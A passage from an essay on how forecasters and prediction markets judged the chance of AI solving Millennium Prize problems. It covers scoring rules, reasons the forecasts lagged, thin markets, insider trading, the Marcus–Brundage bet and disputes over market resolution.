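In odds, that is a move from 1:19 to 1:1. If 5% was a sensible starting price, the move is justified only if the week's news was 19 times as likely in a world where P versus NP is resolved before 2028 as in one where it isn't. A proof in number theory seems unlikely to be such strong evidence, but the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, also came out that week and are more relevant. Mowshowitz thought the market had overreacted, but that 5% had been too low. He also thought a 16% chance of a verified solution within the next 37 days was too high, and the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low.

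### How to score a forecast

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from the outcome. For a forecast $q$, it is

$$(q-o)^2,$$

where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster gave a 10% chance to AI solving a second Millennium problem by the end of 2026, and that the Riemann proof counts. The score is

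$$(0.1-1)^2=0.81,$$

which is much worse than 0.25. But a good forecaster should sometimes get scores like this. Events with a true probability of 10% happen one time in ten, so the forecaster will score 0.81 once and 0.01 nine times, on average:

$$0.1\times0.81+0.9\times0.01=0.09.$$

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. One event can't show whether this is true, because a 10% forecast allows for either outcome. Twenty independent events would be more informative, because if a calibrated forecaster gives each a 10% chance, six or more will happen only about 1% of the time. The mathematical results of 2026 weren't independent, though, because the same few companies and models produced most of them. Someone who underestimated those models would have missed many results for a single reason.

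A single event can still count heavily against an extreme forecast. Mowshowitz describes one from Claude, which put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Its biggest mistake, as it later acknowledged, was failing to consider that someone might be asking because a proof already existed. A 10% forecast would have given the proof 200 times the probability that Claude's did. The Brier score hardly reflects this difference, at 0.999 for Claude's forecast and 0.81 for the 10% forecast. The logarithmic score, $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability given to the actual outcome, penalizes extreme confidence much more, at 7.6 for Claude's forecast and 2.3 for the other.

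A question's wording can also turn a good score into a bad one. Mayland's 2% for 2027 was a forecast of the Clay institute's procedures, which he read correctly. If the institute follows its usual timetable, his forecast will score an almost perfect 0.0004. If LEAP had asked only whether AI would produce a correct solution by 2027, the same 2% would score 0.96.

Comparing forecasters takes many questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, but results varied so much between questions that the sample can't show which team was better, and a forecast about a single theorem would be far weaker evidence of who forecasts better.

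### Why the forecasts were late

LEAP's median expert also expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier in 2026. That question could be resolved without a committee or a two-year wait. Both forecasts missed in the same direction, so the experts probably underestimated how quickly AI was improving at mathematics rather than just being unlucky.

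One cause, at least on Metaculus, was that many users make a forecast and don't come back to update it. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, but the old ones still slow changes in the combined estimate. Mowshowitz therefore assumes that an up-to-date forecast in November would have been somewhat earlier than 2035, but still much later than 2026.

Many of the markets were also thin, with very few traders. In July 2025, Mantic's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* showed a price of 31%. That month, Mantic's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* showed 55% for 2025 to 2029, which is almost the same event. In a busy real-money market, traders would buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one until the gap closed. The second market had only 46 traders, and traders could earn only play money by closing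 the gap.

Metaculus had similar inconsistencies. A group question from November 2025, with 21 forecasters, put the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059, more than fifteen years later than the separate question had in July. The median forecast for an AI working independently slipped by two years, from December 2033 in January 2025, with 14 forecasters, to December 2035 in a later forecast, with 17. Three new, more pessimistic forecasters could cause this shift without anyone else changing their mind.

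Prices in thin markets can overstate the chance of a milestone. In June 2026, Kalshi's price implied a 13% chance that a Millennium Prize would be awarded before 2028. This was almost impossible under the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules, which require a two-year wait after publication, because nobody had published a plausible solution in time. Unless traders expected the institute to relax its rules, 13% was far too high.

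Reasoning from past rates pulled the forecasts later too. Only one Millennium problem had fallen in the 25 years since the institute chose them. At a steady 4% a year, the chance of another solution within five years is

$$1-0.96^5\approx18\%,$$

which is close to LEAP's median for 2030. That may be a coincidence, and the forecasters also had to allow for the Clay rules. Mayland thought the historical rate was even lower, because the problems had been around for about a century on average when he made his forecast.

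Past rates are a reasonable starting point when the people and tools stay much the same, but here the solver was changing every few months. Better information came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, although he had an obvious interest in exaggerating. At the beginning of 2025, he said that his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem, and later press reports suggested it was Navier–Stokes. AI solved that problem about twenty months later, though at OpenAI. Mayland said that deciding whether Hassabis was serious was the biggest single influence on his forecast, and he was surprised that others on the panel hadn't given the statement more weight.

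### Secret work and insider trading

Forecasters also had to guess what companies were doing in private. By their own accounts, Alpöge had the Riemann proof for four days before he announced it, and OpenAI had its Navier–Stokes proof for three. During those days, even a careful forecast based on everything in print could be completely wrong.

There were some public clues. Readers could have taken Anthropic's August report on Claude's failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that the full proof was out of reach, or that the company was making progress on it. OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof in October was a stronger clue. Around that time, Tao, who knew far more number theory than most forecasters, suggested 2050.

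People who know about an unannounced proof can make money from it. If a contract costs 5 cents and pays $1 when someone announces a proof, an insider can multiply the stake by twenty. Kalshi's rules for the Millennium market bar anyone with important non-public information from trading. They also bar employees of the organizations Kalshi uses to confirm the outcome, including the Clay institute.

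Such a ban is hard to enforce. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). An exchange can see who bought before a sudden announcement, but it would still have to find out what that person knew. A mathematician's friends, referees and computing staff might all have heard about the result beforehand.

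Insider trades make prices more accurate, but that accuracy can also expose secrets. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, describes how bets on Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based prediction market, have revealed military plans. A bet on a theorem could similarly tip off a rival. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes attempt after hearing a rumour, and an overnight price jump would give anyone watching the market a similar hint. Ordinary traders may also leave if they keep losing to people who already know the answer, which would make the markets even thinner. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone traded on advance knowledge of the Riemann proof.

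### Gary Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage

Häggström recalls that in September 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis. At the end of that year Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks they listed by the end of 2027. A panel of judges decides, and the loser gives money to a charity of the winner's choice.

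Most of the tasks have nothing to do with mathematics. They include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. One task is to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature, written in ordinary language, into a form that a computer can check.

AI has improved greatly at this task since 2024, as the formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups show. The judges will have difficulty with the word "arbitrary", because a company chooses which proofs to formalize and can leave its failures unreported. A fair test would draw perhaps fifty published proofs at random from many fields, set a budget for each, and ask specialists to confirm that the formal statements match the originals. The judges would also have to decide what success rate is high enough, since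 some published proofs contain errors and can't be formalized as written.

Brundage looks likely to win this item if the judges don't insist on perfection. The bet has more than a year to run, and one item out of ten can't settle it. Another item requires Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement. The Riemann proof would be a poor candidate for it, since Alpöge chose the proof's starting ideas.

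### How the questions get settled

Markets are easy to settle after an uneventful year. Orrery's *Resolution Risk* lists one on whether anyone would solve a Millennium Prize Problem before the end of 2025. It used the Clay institute's website as its source and settled as no. The results of 2026 will be harder to judge. By early December, no official settlement of the main Riemann questions, or formal dispute about one, seems to have been made public.

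The question about OpenAI proving the hypothesis first should resolve to no. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that the prizes were still unclaimed on 3 December, so the Kalshi market on the next prize cannot resolve yet.

In February 2026, the forecast on Mantic's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* was 75% for "No proof" and 20% for a collaboration between humans and AI. To count, a proof has to appear in a prestigious journal. If nobody turns Alpöge's code into a paper that referees can read before the market's deadline, the market should resolve to "No proof" under its terms, although mathematicians have known since November 2026 that the hypothesis is true. People who bet on a collaboration would then lose even though they correctly expected a proof.

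The wording of the Kalshi rules could also cause a dispute, because they require "a positive proof as originally stated, not a counterexample or disproof". OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is a positive proof of one of the four official statements, but a trader could also describe it as a counterexample to the claim that flows always stay smooth. The first reading would be much more sensible if the Clay institute awarded the prize for the result, but a trader who had bet the other way could still use the wording to argue for the second.

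A badly drafted deadline can also cause trouble. The title of Mantic's market *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* refers to the end of 2028, but trading closes at the end of 2027. One commenter also asked where the market's author would draw the line between an AI working alone and a mathematician using a computer for one step. Alpöge and Claude's proof falls between the two.

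Exchanges can settle the same question differently, even when millions of people watched the event. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* describes markets on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026. She danced on stage and appeared to mouth the lyrics. Polymarket paid the yes side in full, while Kalshi called the outcome ambiguous and settled at the last traded price, which paid the yes side 26 cents on the dollar. One trader then complained to the federal regulator. Whether an AI solved a problem is at least as open to dispute, and the evidence needed to decide is often in a company's private logs.
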